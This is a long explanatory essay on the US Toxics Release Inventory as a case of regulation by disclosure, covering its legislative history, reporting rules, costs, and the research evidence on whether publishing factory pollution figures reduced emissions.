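# The Toxics Release Inventory and regulation by disclosure as a model for AI reporting

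## What is the Toxics Release Inventory and how does it work?

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public register of industrial pollution in the United States. Factories, mines, power plants and certain other sites report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. A release is any emission to air or water or any land disposal, whether or not the law permitted it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then publishes the figures for each site and chemical. Congress created the register in 1986, in section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA).

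The TRI became the standard example of regulation by disclosure. Under this approach, a government requires organisations to publish facts about themselves and relies on readers (neighbours, reporters, investors, sometimes the organisation's own managers) to push them to change their conduct. Lawmakers who write reporting duties for AI developers are relying at least partly on the same mechanism, and they can draw on almost forty years of experience with the TRI.

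### From Bhopal to a register of routine pollution

In early December 1984, a cloud of methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years* puts the death toll at 3,800, with tens of thousands injured; other counts differ, and many survivors died later. In August 1985, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, showed that chemical accidents like this could also threaten communities in the United States. The cloud of methylene chloride and aldicarb oxime, two chemicals used to make a pesticide, injured six workers and sent more than a hundred residents to the hospital.

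Congress passed EPCRA in October 1986, and most of the Act deals with accidents. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* lists the duties section by section. Under sections 301 to 303, local committees write chemical emergency plans, and any site that holds more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance must help them. Under section 304, a site that has an accident must tell state and local officials immediately and follow up with a detailed written report. Sections 311 and 312 require sites to give the fire department and local planners an inventory of the hazardous chemicals on the premises.

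Section 313, the TRI, requires one report a year totalling all the pollution that left the site in the previous calendar year. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes these releases as generally intentional and lawful. Examples include vapour going up a stack and metal-bearing waste going to a landfill. The inventory therefore does not itself address the kind of accident that prompted the law. A plant could file accurate TRI reports every year and still be at risk of a disastrous leak. Such a leak would add to the plant's total for the year, but the public would not see that total until months afterward.

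According to Graham and Miller, Congress added the register of routine pollution to a law about chemical accidents at the last minute, and few people noticed. Three senators, Robert Stafford, Frank Lautenberg and Lloyd Bentsen, did most of the negotiating. Two researchers working with INFORM, an environmental research group in New York, had been explaining to congressional staff how little anyone knew about toxic pollution. In the mid-1980s the National Research Council concluded that the country had no coherent national picture of where key toxic chemicals were going. By 1986 federal regulators had restricted only one class of chemicals as an unreasonable risk, chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans. The sponsors argued that people had a right to know about toxic pollution where they lived and worked.

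Manufacturers fought to narrow the proposal, with considerable success. According to Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in the case study *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution*, they limited which chemicals and companies it covered, kept out any duty to report how much of a chemical a plant *uses*, and won the right to estimate releases. EPA resisted more out of indifference, seeing the proposal as a burdensome paperwork requirement. Graham and Miller write that most environmental groups also took little interest, because publishing numbers looked weak next to pollution limits backed by strict penalties. According to Beierle (2003), in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*, EPA continued to regard the register as outside its core mission until reported releases began to fall steeply.

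### Who has to report

A site has to report only if it meets all three conditions in section 313, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Toxic chemical release forms*.

- It belongs to a covered industry. In 1986 that meant manufacturing and nothing else.
- It has at least ten full-time employees, which EPA's rules count as 20,000 hours of work a year.
- During the calendar year it manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or "otherwise used" more than 10,000 pounds of it.

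Congress phased in the 25,000-pound threshold, starting at 75,000 pounds for the first reports in 1988 and 50,000 for the next year's. "Manufacture" includes making or importing a chemical. "Process" means only preparing a chemical for sale, on its own or as part of a product. "Otherwise used" covers many other uses, such as cleaning machine parts with a solvent.

Sites apply these thresholds to each chemical separately, so a factory that processes 20,000 pounds each of ten listed chemicals does not have to report any of them, although it handles 200,000 pounds in all. The thresholds also depend on how much of a chemical a site handles, not how much it releases.

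Take two plants, both in a covered industry and both with fifty employees. Plant A processes 26,000 pounds of a listed solvent into paint and loses 500 pounds of it to the air. It must report. Plant B manufactures 24,000 pounds of the same chemical as an unwanted by-product and vents every pound. Plant B releases 48 times as much as Plant A, and has no duty to report any of it. (If Plant B had instead bought the 24,000 pounds to clean its equipment, the 10,000-pound threshold would apply and it would have to file.)

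If those 500 pounds are the only waste Plant A has to count, it can file a short report, Form A, instead of the full one, Form R. On Form A, the plant certifies that it handled the chemical and kept its waste within 500 pounds, but gives no release figures.

Basing the threshold on the amount of a chemical a firm buys or makes has a practical advantage, because the firm can find that amount in its own records. A threshold based on releases would require every small plant to work out its releases just to learn whether it had to report them. But the current rule leaves out releases from sites below the threshold. The statute limits this gap somewhat. EPA may change the threshold for a chemical, but only to a level that still captures a substantial majority of total releases from the sites section 313 covers. EPA can also order an individual site to report because of what it emits or how close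 it is to where people live. It used this power in December 2021 to extend reporting to 29 facilities for ethylene oxide and 16 for ethylene glycol, according to EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*.

### What they report, and what happens if they don't

A site files a separate Form R for each chemical. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* lists what the form must include. The site gives its name, address, parent company and a public contact. It reports what it does with the chemical, the largest amount it had on site at any time in the year, and how much it released into air, water and land. It also reports how much it shipped elsewhere as waste and to whom, how it treats waste on site, and what it did to generate less waste. A senior manager signs to certify that the report is accurate and complete. A firm that can substantiate a trade-secret claim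 may keep the chemical's identity from the public.

A firm may report using monitoring data that it already collects under other laws, and where it has none the statute accepts "reasonable estimates", so no firm has to take measurements just for the inventory. Beierle reports that industry won this concession by arguing about cost. Firms can choose among estimating methods and switch between them, so reported releases can change when actual releases have not. Graham and Miller describe how the pulp and paper industry's trade association adopted new methods for 1994, which caused the mills' reported air emissions of methanol to rise significantly, in some cases by a factor of ten. Reports of small releases are even less precise, because a site can usually tick one of three ranges for releases below 1,000 pounds instead of giving a figure.

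Reports are due on 1 July for the previous calendar year. For the first deadline, in 1988, over 19,000 factories submitted more than 74,000 forms, and EPA published the first national summary in June 1989. In 1985, Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that industry put 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and he recalled that companies denounced the number as "environmental paranoia". The companies' own first reports, though crude, came to 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much.

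The statute requires EPA to keep the data in a computer database open to anyone. For a long time the data were already old when they were published. Fung, Graham and Weil note that the public got the factory-level figures for 2004 in April 2006. EPA now posts a preliminary dataset within weeks of the July deadline and a finished national analysis within about seven months. This is much faster, but a reader who looks up a plant in August still sees what it released eight to twenty months earlier.

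The eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* lists a current maximum penalty of $71,545, up from $25,000 in the original Act. The TRI regulation, as quoted in Lion Technology's *EPA to Revise 40 CFR, Clarify Penalty Dollar Amounts* (2024), applies the maximum per day and per violation, so a firm that files a single form thirty days late could in theory be fined $2.1 million.

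These penalties are for bad reporting, not for pollution. A plant that releases ten million pounds of a chemical and reports it accurately and on time owes nothing under section 313, while a plant that crosses the reporting threshold and forgets to file its form has broken the law even if it released only ten pounds. Other statutes, such as the Clean Air Act, do limit some of the same emissions. EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* contrasts the register with federal programmes like these, which set standards and specify how facilities must operate.

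### How the register grew

The first list of chemicals was a shortcut that merged two lists officials in New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own states' purposes. EPA can add or remove chemicals by rule, and anyone may petition it to do so. In 1994 it added 286 chemicals and categories at once, which took the list past 600. EPA's *TRI-Listed Chemicals*, as updated in March 2026, lists 799 individual chemicals and 33 categories.

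The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 required sites to also report how much of each chemical they recycle, treat or burn for energy. Graham and Miller found that in 1999 only about 10 percent of manufacturers' reported toxic waste counted as a release, so a register of releases alone would have omitted most of the waste.

Adding new industries changed the inventory even more. President Clinton ordered federal facilities to report in 1993, and in 1997 EPA added seven sectors, including metal mining, coal mining and electric power (natural gas processing followed in 2021). In 1999, 108 metal mines reported 4.0 billion pounds of releases, nearly all of it on-site land disposal, compared with 2.3 billion from some 20,700 factories in the original manufacturing industries. For its first decade, the national total had left out what was probably its largest component, because the industry codes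 Congress wrote into the Act did not cover mining.

EPA has also lowered the thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in the body, for which 25,000 pounds is far too high. A 1999 rule lowered the thresholds for 18 such chemicals already on the list and added several more, and in 2001 EPA lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds. That threshold now also applies to the listed PFAS, a large family of very long-lasting industrial compounds. Congress put more than 150 of them on the list in December 2019 and set up a process that adds others automatically each year. The latest addition, which EPA announced in February 2026, brought the number of listed PFAS to 206.

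The inventory has not always expanded. In 2006 the Bush administration let more sites use the short Form A, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. EPA considered adding reporting of chemical *use* in 1991, but the federal inventory has never included it. Each time the idea has come up, industry has argued that it would expose trade secrets and add paperwork.

### What it costs, and who copied it

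EPA estimates that one Form R takes an average of 35.7 hours of work, or about $2,830 at its assumed wage of $79.23 an hour. The average site reports on three or four chemicals. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2024) gives national totals of 24,742 respondents, 3.6 million hours and $285 million a year. Roughly a fifth of those hours are spent at sites that check the rules and conclude they don't have to report. EPA's own costs are much smaller, about $3.6 million a year.

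These are the agency's estimates, and a large, complicated plant will spend more than the average, but companies no longer seem to contest them much. For the latest renewal, EPA consulted nine outside organisations, including the American Chemistry Council and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, about the figures. It received one comment, which it judged not substantive.

In 2003 Beierle called the TRI the "most recognized and copied" disclosure programme in environmental management. Canada has an equivalent register, similar enough that the North American Commission for Environmental Cooperation could compare the two countries' figures in its annual reports. In the United States, Congress applied the method to drinking water by requiring suppliers to send their customers regular reports on the contaminants they detect. The TRI was worth copying because reported releases fell by nearly half in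 little more than a decade.

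## Did publishing the figures make factories pollute less?

Reported releases fell fast. Fung and O'Rourke (2000), in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, calculate that releases and waste transfers of the listed chemicals dropped by 45 percent between 1988 and 1995. Beierle gives a figure of 46 percent for the inventory's first eleven years. Brett (2024), in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, cites EPA figures showing an early drop of 44 percent and a drop of 58 percent between 1988 and 2005.

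People who disagreed about most environmental rules credited the TRI with reducing pollution. Environmental groups praised it, and an environmental manager at Dow Chemical said mandatory disclosure had done more than all other legislation combined to get companies to cut emissions voluntarily. They were right only if factories actually released less and did so because of the TRI.

### Did releases really fall?

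The totals are based on companies' own estimates, and for years hardly anyone checked them. Fung and O'Rourke report that EPA inspected about 3 percent of firms in a given year, and that up to a third of the facilities covered by the law failed to comply with the reporting rules. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found forms with the wrong address or parent company, and some with totals smaller than the sum of their parts. Brett cites early work suggesting that true releases could be up to 2.5 times those reported.

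These errors are a problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular plant emits, but they distort the trend only if they change over time. If every plant had reported 40 percent of its true releases in both 1988 and 1995, the totals would be far too low, but the percentage fall would still be correct.

Some factories did pollute less, but reported figures can improve without any physical change at the plant. Fung and O'Rourke describe "phantom" reductions, in which a company improved its numbers by redefining its on-site recycling as "in-process recovery." Changes in method can also raise the totals, as happened when pulp mills re-estimated their methanol releases.

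In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton checked the reports against measurements of the surrounding air and found that large drops in reported air emissions did not always come with similar drops at EPA's monitors. A mismatch doesn't prove that a plant misreported, since monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from plants too small to report. But a large reported drop isn't enough on its own to show that a plant polluted less.

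The reporting thresholds create a different problem. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 may stop reporting it, and its releases then count as zero in the national total. Lori Snyder, who later published as Lori Bennear, estimated the size of this effect in a paper collected in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), and published a final version in 2008. She used data from Massachusetts, where state law requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use and how much they release. The state's form also has an optional question about why a plant stopped reporting a chemical.

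Between 1990 and 1999 there were 3,758 cases in which a Massachusetts plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. In about a third of them, the plant answered an optional question about why it had stopped reporting. Two-thirds of the plants' answers were that they still used the chemical, but in an amount below the reporting threshold. Snyder then predicted the reason in the unanswered cases using how far each plant had previously been from the threshold.

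Her worst case assumes that every plant that fell below the threshold continued indefinitely to release the last amount it had reported. On that assumption, about 40 percent of the state's apparent decline was artificial, leaving about 60 percent. The assumption is deliberately extreme, because a plant that uses less of a solvent will usually release less of it too. Rankings of individual plants are affected more. When she sorted plants into quarters from cleanest to dirtiest, the missing releases could put a plant in the wrong quarter as often as 45 percent of the time. Nobody can repeat the analysis nationally with TRI data alone, because the data don't include chemical use.

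Even a perfectly accurate total has another flaw, because it adds up pounds of very different chemicals. If a plant releases chemicals A and B, the total counts a pound of each equally, even if a pound of B does a thousand times as much harm.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical A (harm per pound: 1) | 100,000 lb | 50,000 lb |
| Chemical B (harm per pound: 1,000) | 100 lb | 300 lb |
| Total pounds released | 100,100 | 50,300 |
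| Total harm (pounds × harm per pound) | 200,000 | 350,000 |

The plant has halved its releases but raised the hazard by 75 percent. A manager could do this in good faith by replacing a large amount of a fairly mild solvent with a small amount of a more toxic one. Measuring releases in pounds also ignores who is exposed. As Snyder points out, a pound released in rural Oklahoma may not have the same effect as a pound released in downtown Manhattan. EPA has since built a model that weights releases by toxicity and exposure, but the famous percentages all use unweighted pounds.

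Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of plants responded when EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the list. Large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones.

The best evidence that at least some of the fall was physical comes from Bui's study of oil refineries. She chose refineries because crude oil makes up more than 90 percent of their inputs, so refiners have little scope to swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one. She matched their TRI reports for 1987 to 1995 with confidential Census data on what each plant bought and produced. Toxic air releases fell by about 40 percent, or some 42 million pounds, between 1988 and 1995. Toxic water releases rose by more than half, but the increase was less than 3 million pounds.

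Refineries made these reductions even though their output rose over the period and they produced more petrol and jet fuel, which are associated with higher releases. Bui had to rely on the refineries' own figures for releases, but the cleaner plants were also slightly less productive, as one would expect if they were spending money on real pollution controls.

### Would they have fallen anyway?

Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before the TRI, so there is no earlier trend to show whether releases were already falling just as fast. Researchers often drop even the first year of reports, for 1987, as too unreliable. There was also no obvious comparison group, because the reporting requirement began across the whole country at once and there are no figures for exempt plants.

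Some or all of the fall in releases might be due to other policies. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the Act's rules cover some of the chemicals in the TRI. EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme also asked companies to cut their releases of 17 high-priority chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995.

Some of the effect of the 33/50 programme and the 1990 amendments should still be credited to the TRI, however. The programme used TRI data to set its baseline and track its progress, and Beierle notes that EPA's air office used the data to help strengthen the toxics part of the amendments. Without the register, both would have looked different, or perhaps not existed. The size of the TRI's effect therefore depends partly on whether one counts what governments did with the figures.

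As a rough substitute for a comparison group, Fung and O'Rourke use the common air pollutants that the Clean Air Act had regulated for years, such as carbon monoxide and sulphur oxides. Industrial emissions of these barely fell between 1988 and 1995, and a couple rose by around 5 percent, while TRI releases dropped by almost half. They rightly call the evidence tentative, since some pollutants are harder to cut than others. Carbon monoxide comes from burning fuel, which a factory can't easily stop doing, but it may be able to replace a degreasing solvent in a few months.

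### The share-price studies

Economists looked for a sharper test in the stock market. The idea is that if publication hurts a polluting company's share price, its managers have a reason to clean up. The method, called an event study, first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market. The "abnormal return" on the day of an announcement is the actual return minus the return one would have predicted:

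abnormal return = r − (α + β × r_m)

Here r is the share's return that day, r_m is the market's return, and α and β are estimated from past returns. If a share normally moves one for one with the market (α = 0, β = 1) and drops 1 percent on a day when the market is flat, its abnormal return is −1 percent.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the first release of TRI data, in June 1989. Companies with TRI reports had statistically significant negative abnormal returns that day, losing an average of $4.1 million in stock value each. Print journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day of the release later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

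The fall in some companies' share prices before they cut emissions is the most direct evidence that publication changed behaviour, and it fits the theory. But investors may have predicted the cuts rather than caused them. If they expected regulators to go after certain companies, those companies' shares would fall and their emissions would later fall too, even if no manager looked at the share price. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, still holds that the TRI clearly caused firms to improve. He concedes that nobody fully understands how, and that in studies of other bad environmental news, such as spills and prosecutions, share prices may have fallen only because investors expected fines and clean-up costs.

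Bui also found a statistical problem. All companies' TRI data come out on the same day, so their abnormal returns aren't independent. If bad news about oil prices arrives that morning, the shares of fifty oil companies will fall together, and a researcher who treats them as fifty separate observations will be much too confident in the result. Her uncorrected results for oil companies resembled the earlier ones, with an abnormal return of about −0.7 percent on the first announcement day. She then combined the reporting companies into a single portfolio and looked at 50 trading days around the annual announcements. Returns were significantly abnormal at the 5 percent level on only four of those days, two up and two down, and chance alone would produce two or three.

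Her correction covers one industry, and a chemical company's investors may care more about toxic releases than an oil company's do. Connors, Johnston and Gao (2013) found in *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* that market reactions differed across three highly polluting industries. But there is another reason to doubt that share prices caused most of the improvement. In Doshi and colleagues' study, plants belonging to privately held firms, which have no share price to protect, improved faster than average.

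### Waste moved, and rules next door

In *Toxics Release Information*, Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) argue that repeated publication lets investors compare a company with its past and its rivals. They found that chemical companies suffered significant stock market losses on the day after the data came out in each year from 1990 to 1994. These losses were followed by lower releases at the companies' own sites but larger shipments of waste to other sites, and the effect on the total toxic waste the companies generated was negligible.

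So the companies seem to have moved their waste without making less of it. How bad that is depends on where the waste went. A solvent that a plant used to vent over a neighbourhood may now go to a recycler, or to an incinerator that destroys nearly all of it. Either way, the neighbours are better off, even though the waste total hasn't changed. If it went to a landfill in another county, much less has improved. The result is evidence against the claim that disclosure made production cleaner, but disclosure may still have affected pollution, and the on-site reductions are, if anything, evidence that it did.

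Bui also found that refineries released less toxic material in counties that failed national air-quality standards, where the rules on ordinary air pollutants are much stricter. The difference was about 2.6 pounds per barrel of daily capacity, compared with an average of 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on running their controls for ordinary air pollution also released fewer toxics into the air. Some of the fall that people credit to the TRI was therefore probably a side effect of the rules on ordinary air pollutants.

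Bui also found that refineries in states that had added further reporting, education or technical help to the federal register were no cleaner than those in states that had added nothing. Refineries were much cleaner in states that had set numerical targets for cutting TRI chemicals. After a state adopted a target, its refineries released at least 10 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity than refineries elsewhere, allowing for how dirty they had been at the start. Bui concludes that the TRI probably worked mostly through state and local governments, which saw the figures and then regulated.

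Local pressure may have played a part too. Kraft, Abel and Stephan, in the same EPA collection as Snyder's paper, examined 11,353 facilities between 1991 and 1997. In their model, the share of a state's residents who belonged to conservation groups was the strongest predictor of whether more of its plants cut releases than raised them. Campaigners using the data could explain this, but so could stricter laws in states with many environmentalists. The model also did poorly at explaining changes in total waste.

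### Brett's case against the register

Brett writes that later studies have shown that the TRI "has not led to meaningful reductions in toxic releases over time", and that the apparent reductions are largely "paper changes". She acknowledges that a few companies, including Monsanto, changed their behavior, but notes that these examples all date from the TRI's first years.

She is right that the headline percentages prove very little, and that many admirers of the TRI kept quoting them long after economists had raised doubts. But the studies she relies on don't support the stronger claim. She cites Khanna and colleagues to show that firms were largely manipulating reporting requirements without changing their total toxic releases. In that study, the total waste *generated* held steady, but releases at the companies' own sites fell. Sending waste to a treatment plant is a physical change, and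 the sender has to report the shipment.

Her other main support is Grant and Jones (2004), *Do Manufacturers Pollute Less Under the Regulation-Through-Information Regime?*, who used data on individual plants where earlier researchers had used highly aggregated figures. Brett quotes their conclusion that right-to-know programmes have "probably never had any net impact on manufacturers' environmental performance". But they tested only state programmes, comparing plants in states that funded their own right-to-know programme with plants in states that did not. Plants in every state had to file with the TRI, so if the federal register had cut releases by a fifth everywhere, this comparison would not have detected it. Failing to detect a difference between the states also does not show that there was none, particularly with data as noisy as these.

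The timing of the reductions is less damaging than Brett suggests, because an early effect can still last. Kraft and colleagues also note that most of the reductions came in the first five years, but a plant that replaced a solvent in 1990 has avoided those releases every year since.

Brett also calls it "uncontested" that the TRI fails to inform the public. Economists have contested it, using the industries that EPA added in the late 1990s. Those plants had been polluting for years before their first figures came out in 2000, so researchers could study the effect of new information about existing pollution. This avoids much of the difficulty that spoils studies of the original launch. Sanders found that house prices fell by 2 to 3 percent where pollution was newly reported, and Moulton, Sanders and Wentland returned to the same natural experiment in 2019. An earlier study of Massachusetts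 by Bui and Christopher Mayer had found no effect on house prices. The newer work suggests that people notice the data, at least when it surprises them, but it measures home buyers' behavior rather than factory emissions.

I think publishing the figures probably reduced actual emissions, though probably by much less than 45 percent. Nobody has credibly estimated the size of the effect.

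## When does mandatory disclosure change what companies do?

If publishing the figures did cut pollution, either somebody read them and acted, or companies expected that somebody would. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the best-known general account of how this happens. It compares fifteen American disclosure policies and three international ones, on subjects including company accounts, school results and sex offenders' addresses.

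They began as sceptics and concluded that some of the policies worked well and others were costly failures. They chose eighteen fairly mature policies that researchers had already evaluated, rather than a random sample, so the success rate in the book is not the success rate of disclosure laws in general.

### Targeted transparency and the action cycle

Fung and his co-authors call these policies "targeted transparency". The government makes companies or other organisations publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices for a defined public purpose. Freedom-of-information laws, by contrast, open up government in general rather than addressing a particular risk.

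Fung and colleagues treat targeted transparency as a third form of regulation, alongside standards and financial incentives. A company knows what it has to do under a standard and what each pound will cost under a pollution tax. But when a plant manager reports 50,000 pounds of toluene to the TRI, the government doesn't tell them whether that is too much. The manager has to learn that from how other people react, and they are free to ignore the number.

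The authors describe the route from publication to results as an "action cycle":

1. The discloser publishes the facts.
2. Users notice and understand them.
3. Users make different choices.
4. The discloser notices those choices and understands the reason for them.
5. The discloser changes its products or practices, and the risk falls.

A policy can change behaviour without doing any good. Suppose a law requires nutrition labels in order to reduce heart disease, and the labels lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels have changed what people buy, but they have not reduced heart disease.

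Most people spend little time on most decisions, so the authors argue that new facts matter only when they become "embedded" in routines people already have. The facts must bear on something the user wants, reach the user when and where the decision happens, and be easy to understand. Disclosure can fail if even one of these conditions is missing. For example, American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. The notice is simple and highly relevant, but the company has usually decided by the time it arrives. Safety sheets for workplace chemicals are hard to understand, and workers grasp only about 60 percent of what is in them.

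The same conditions apply to the companies that disclose. A cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising for a sugary brand's falling sales when shoppers are avoiding it because of the label. Car makers often need three or four years to design a model, so they can't respond quickly to a bad safety rating.

### Restaurant grades and the TRI

The book's model of successful disclosure is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post a window sign showing the letter grade from their latest inspection. Inspectors apply about a hundred criteria, from food temperature to rodent droppings, and summarize the results as an A, B or C. Customers see the grade while deciding whether to go in, and can usually eat somewhere else. The owner of a restaurant with a C sees revenue fall and knows how to fix the problem. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip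 Leslie found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reexamined the hospital finding with more data and attributed the apparent drop to a salmonella outbreak that had hit southern California before grading began. Even in the book's main example, the evidence that customers responded is stronger than the evidence that fewer of them fell ill.

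The TRI does badly on the same test. A family choosing a house would have to think to look up nearby factories, find the database, and work out whether 40,000 pounds of xylene a year is dangerous. Companies have no single place to look for the public's reaction, which may show up in their share price, sales, reputation or dealings with regulators. Fung and colleagues scored eight of the policies on how well the information fits into each side's decisions, then used published evaluations to judge the policies' results.

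| Policy | Fit with users' decisions | Fit with disclosers' decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | High | Highly effective |
| Restaurant grades | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, gender and income | Moderate to high | Low day to day, high before a merger | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
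| TRI | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemical hazards | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low for workers' reactions, moderate for suppliers' | Moderately effective |
| Heart-surgery death rates | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Plant closures | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The scores match the verdicts fairly well, but the authors assigned the scores themselves and knew the evaluations, so the match is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The TRI also gets the same two scores as the heart-surgery reports and a better verdict. (The authors do rate misreading and gaming as a slightly smaller obstacle for the TRI.)

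They attribute the TRI's better result to users other than the general public. Some members of Congress and federal regulators had wanted tighter control of toxic chemicals for more than a decade but had lacked the data to argue for it. They used the TRI figures at once, and companies with national reputations saw the threat. Some companies acted even earlier. Monsanto went straight to the last step of the cycle, pledging just before the first data were published to cut its releases by 90 percent over three years. Fung and O'Rourke quote its vice chairman's explanation that "we knew the public wasn't going to like it".

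Fung and colleagues' main criticism of the register's design is that it counts pounds of chemicals released. Journalists misread the totals as rankings of danger and used them to name the "worst" polluters, which encouraged companies to manage their totals instead of the risk to health. Fung and colleagues also object to the lack of systematic audits. The book's appendix, *Eighteen Major Cases*, adds that the figures came out slowly even though the technology for nearly real-time reporting already existed.

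### Who puts the pressure on companies?

Seven years before the book, Fung had given ordinary people a much larger role in his account of the TRI. He and O'Rourke call it "populist maxi-min regulation", meaning that the public puts maximum pressure on the minimum performers. Reporters and campaigners use the data to list the worst polluters. Companies on the list clean up, others clean up to stay off it, and the next year's list has new names at the top. Some plant always ranks worst, so the pressure can continue without officials having to decide what level of pollution is acceptable.

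They counted more than 800 newspaper and magazine articles of this kind. In a survey they cite, 85 percent of citizen groups that used the TRI said they had used it to pressure plants, and 58 percent said that plants they had targeted later took steps to produce less waste. In Minnesota, residents and union members campaigned against a manufacturer, Sheldahl, after an environmental group ranked it 45th in the country for emissions of airborne carcinogens. The company agreed to cut its use of these carcinogens by 90 percent over three years.

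These are campaigners' reports of their own successes, and the individual cases are ones that went well. Fung and O'Rourke concede that many companies cut their releases without being targeted. They attribute this to fear of appearing on a future list, which is plausible and fits Monsanto's case, but is hard to test. The 2007 book is more skeptical about the public's role, finding that most advocacy groups had not built the data into their core strategies and that there was little evidence of a lasting response from residents.

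Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, puts more weight on measurement itself. In 2001 he described the TRI as a form of "performance benchmarking". In a later article, *Framing Rules*, he points out that because every plant uses the same forms, definitions and units, a manager can compare a plant with its own past, its sister plants and its competitors. Before the TRI, many corporate officers did not know how much they were releasing, because nobody had asked. Some executives told researchers that having to sign the reports made them look at their total for the first time.

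Karkkainen also explains why a regulator might prefer mandatory disclosure to writing rules. To set limits on water pollution, EPA has to study each pollutant in each industry, and the companies that know the most gain by withholding what they know. He calls this the "information bottleneck". A reporting requirement shifts that work to the companies and leaves them to find the cheapest ways to cut pollution.

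Fung and O'Rourke doubt that companies will cut their emissions very much just because they know what they emit. A manager who finds that the plant is venting expensive solvent will fix the leak because it saves money, but once the profitable repairs are done, further cuts take outside pressure. They note that the chemical industry's trade association sued EPA over the 1994 expansion of the list, and they think companies that fight to keep their figures private are unlikely to make costly cuts voluntarily. They disagree with Karkkainen less than this suggests, since he also credits the TRI with creating regulatory, social and market pressure.

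The law itself may supply much of the pressure to change. Banks have to publish their mortgage lending by race, gender and income, but few borrowers look at the figures. Regulators do, because the Community Reinvestment Act requires them to consider a bank's record of serving its community when the bank applies for a merger. Researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending before such applications. In the book's scoring, a bank has a strong reason to notice the data when it needs a regulator's approval, but little reason in an ordinary year.

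California's Proposition 65 attaches a legal consequence more directly. A business that exposes people to a listed carcinogen or reproductive toxin must warn them or face penalties of up to $2,500 per violation per day. It is exempt if the exposure is below a level the state considers safe. As Karkkainen recounts, businesses that would normally resist regulation therefore gave the state their data and asked it to set thresholds. California soon set nearly 300, much faster than federal agencies had.

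### Evidence from other disclosure rules

We would expect TRI totals to fall under any of these accounts, so we can't use the totals alone to distinguish between them. Comparing different ways of disclosing is more useful.

Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, compared states that distributed raw TRI data on their own plants with states that also processed the data into usable reports and analysis. Distributing raw data lowered the number of pounds released but had little effect on health risks, while processing the data reduced health risks significantly. Companies seem to have improved whatever number the public could see, which is a problem when that number is pounds released rather than health risk. States that pay for analysis may also take pollution more seriously in other ways, so some of the difference may not be due to the reports.

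Drinking water provides a clearer test of whether disclosure works only if people understand the information. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on contaminants. Fung and colleagues use these reports as an example of failure because they are technical, up to a year out of date and hard to compare between towns. But *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008), which covers 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, found that the reports reduced violations. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their violations of drinking-water standards by 30 to 44 percent as a result, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

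Households can't switch water suppliers, so the suppliers were not responding to lost sales. More likely, managers did not want to send every home in town a list of their violations. If so, clear information matters less than the action cycle implies, at least when the bad news is as simple as a broken rule.

Since 2010, large American emitters have had to report their greenhouse gases to EPA, which publishes the figures by facility. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants covered by the programme reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 percent, with a larger effect at plants owned by publicly traded companies. But companies that owned both covered and exempt plants shifted some emissions to the exempt ones. Such shifts lower reported emissions without reducing the total.

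Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found a similar fall in emissions, of about 8 percent, across the programme's facilities. The paper also found evidence that facilities were using their rivals' figures to judge their own performance, which supports Karkkainen. But they seem to have done this because they were worried about future climate laws, under which a plant much dirtier than its peers would have the most to lose.

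### The case against mandated disclosure

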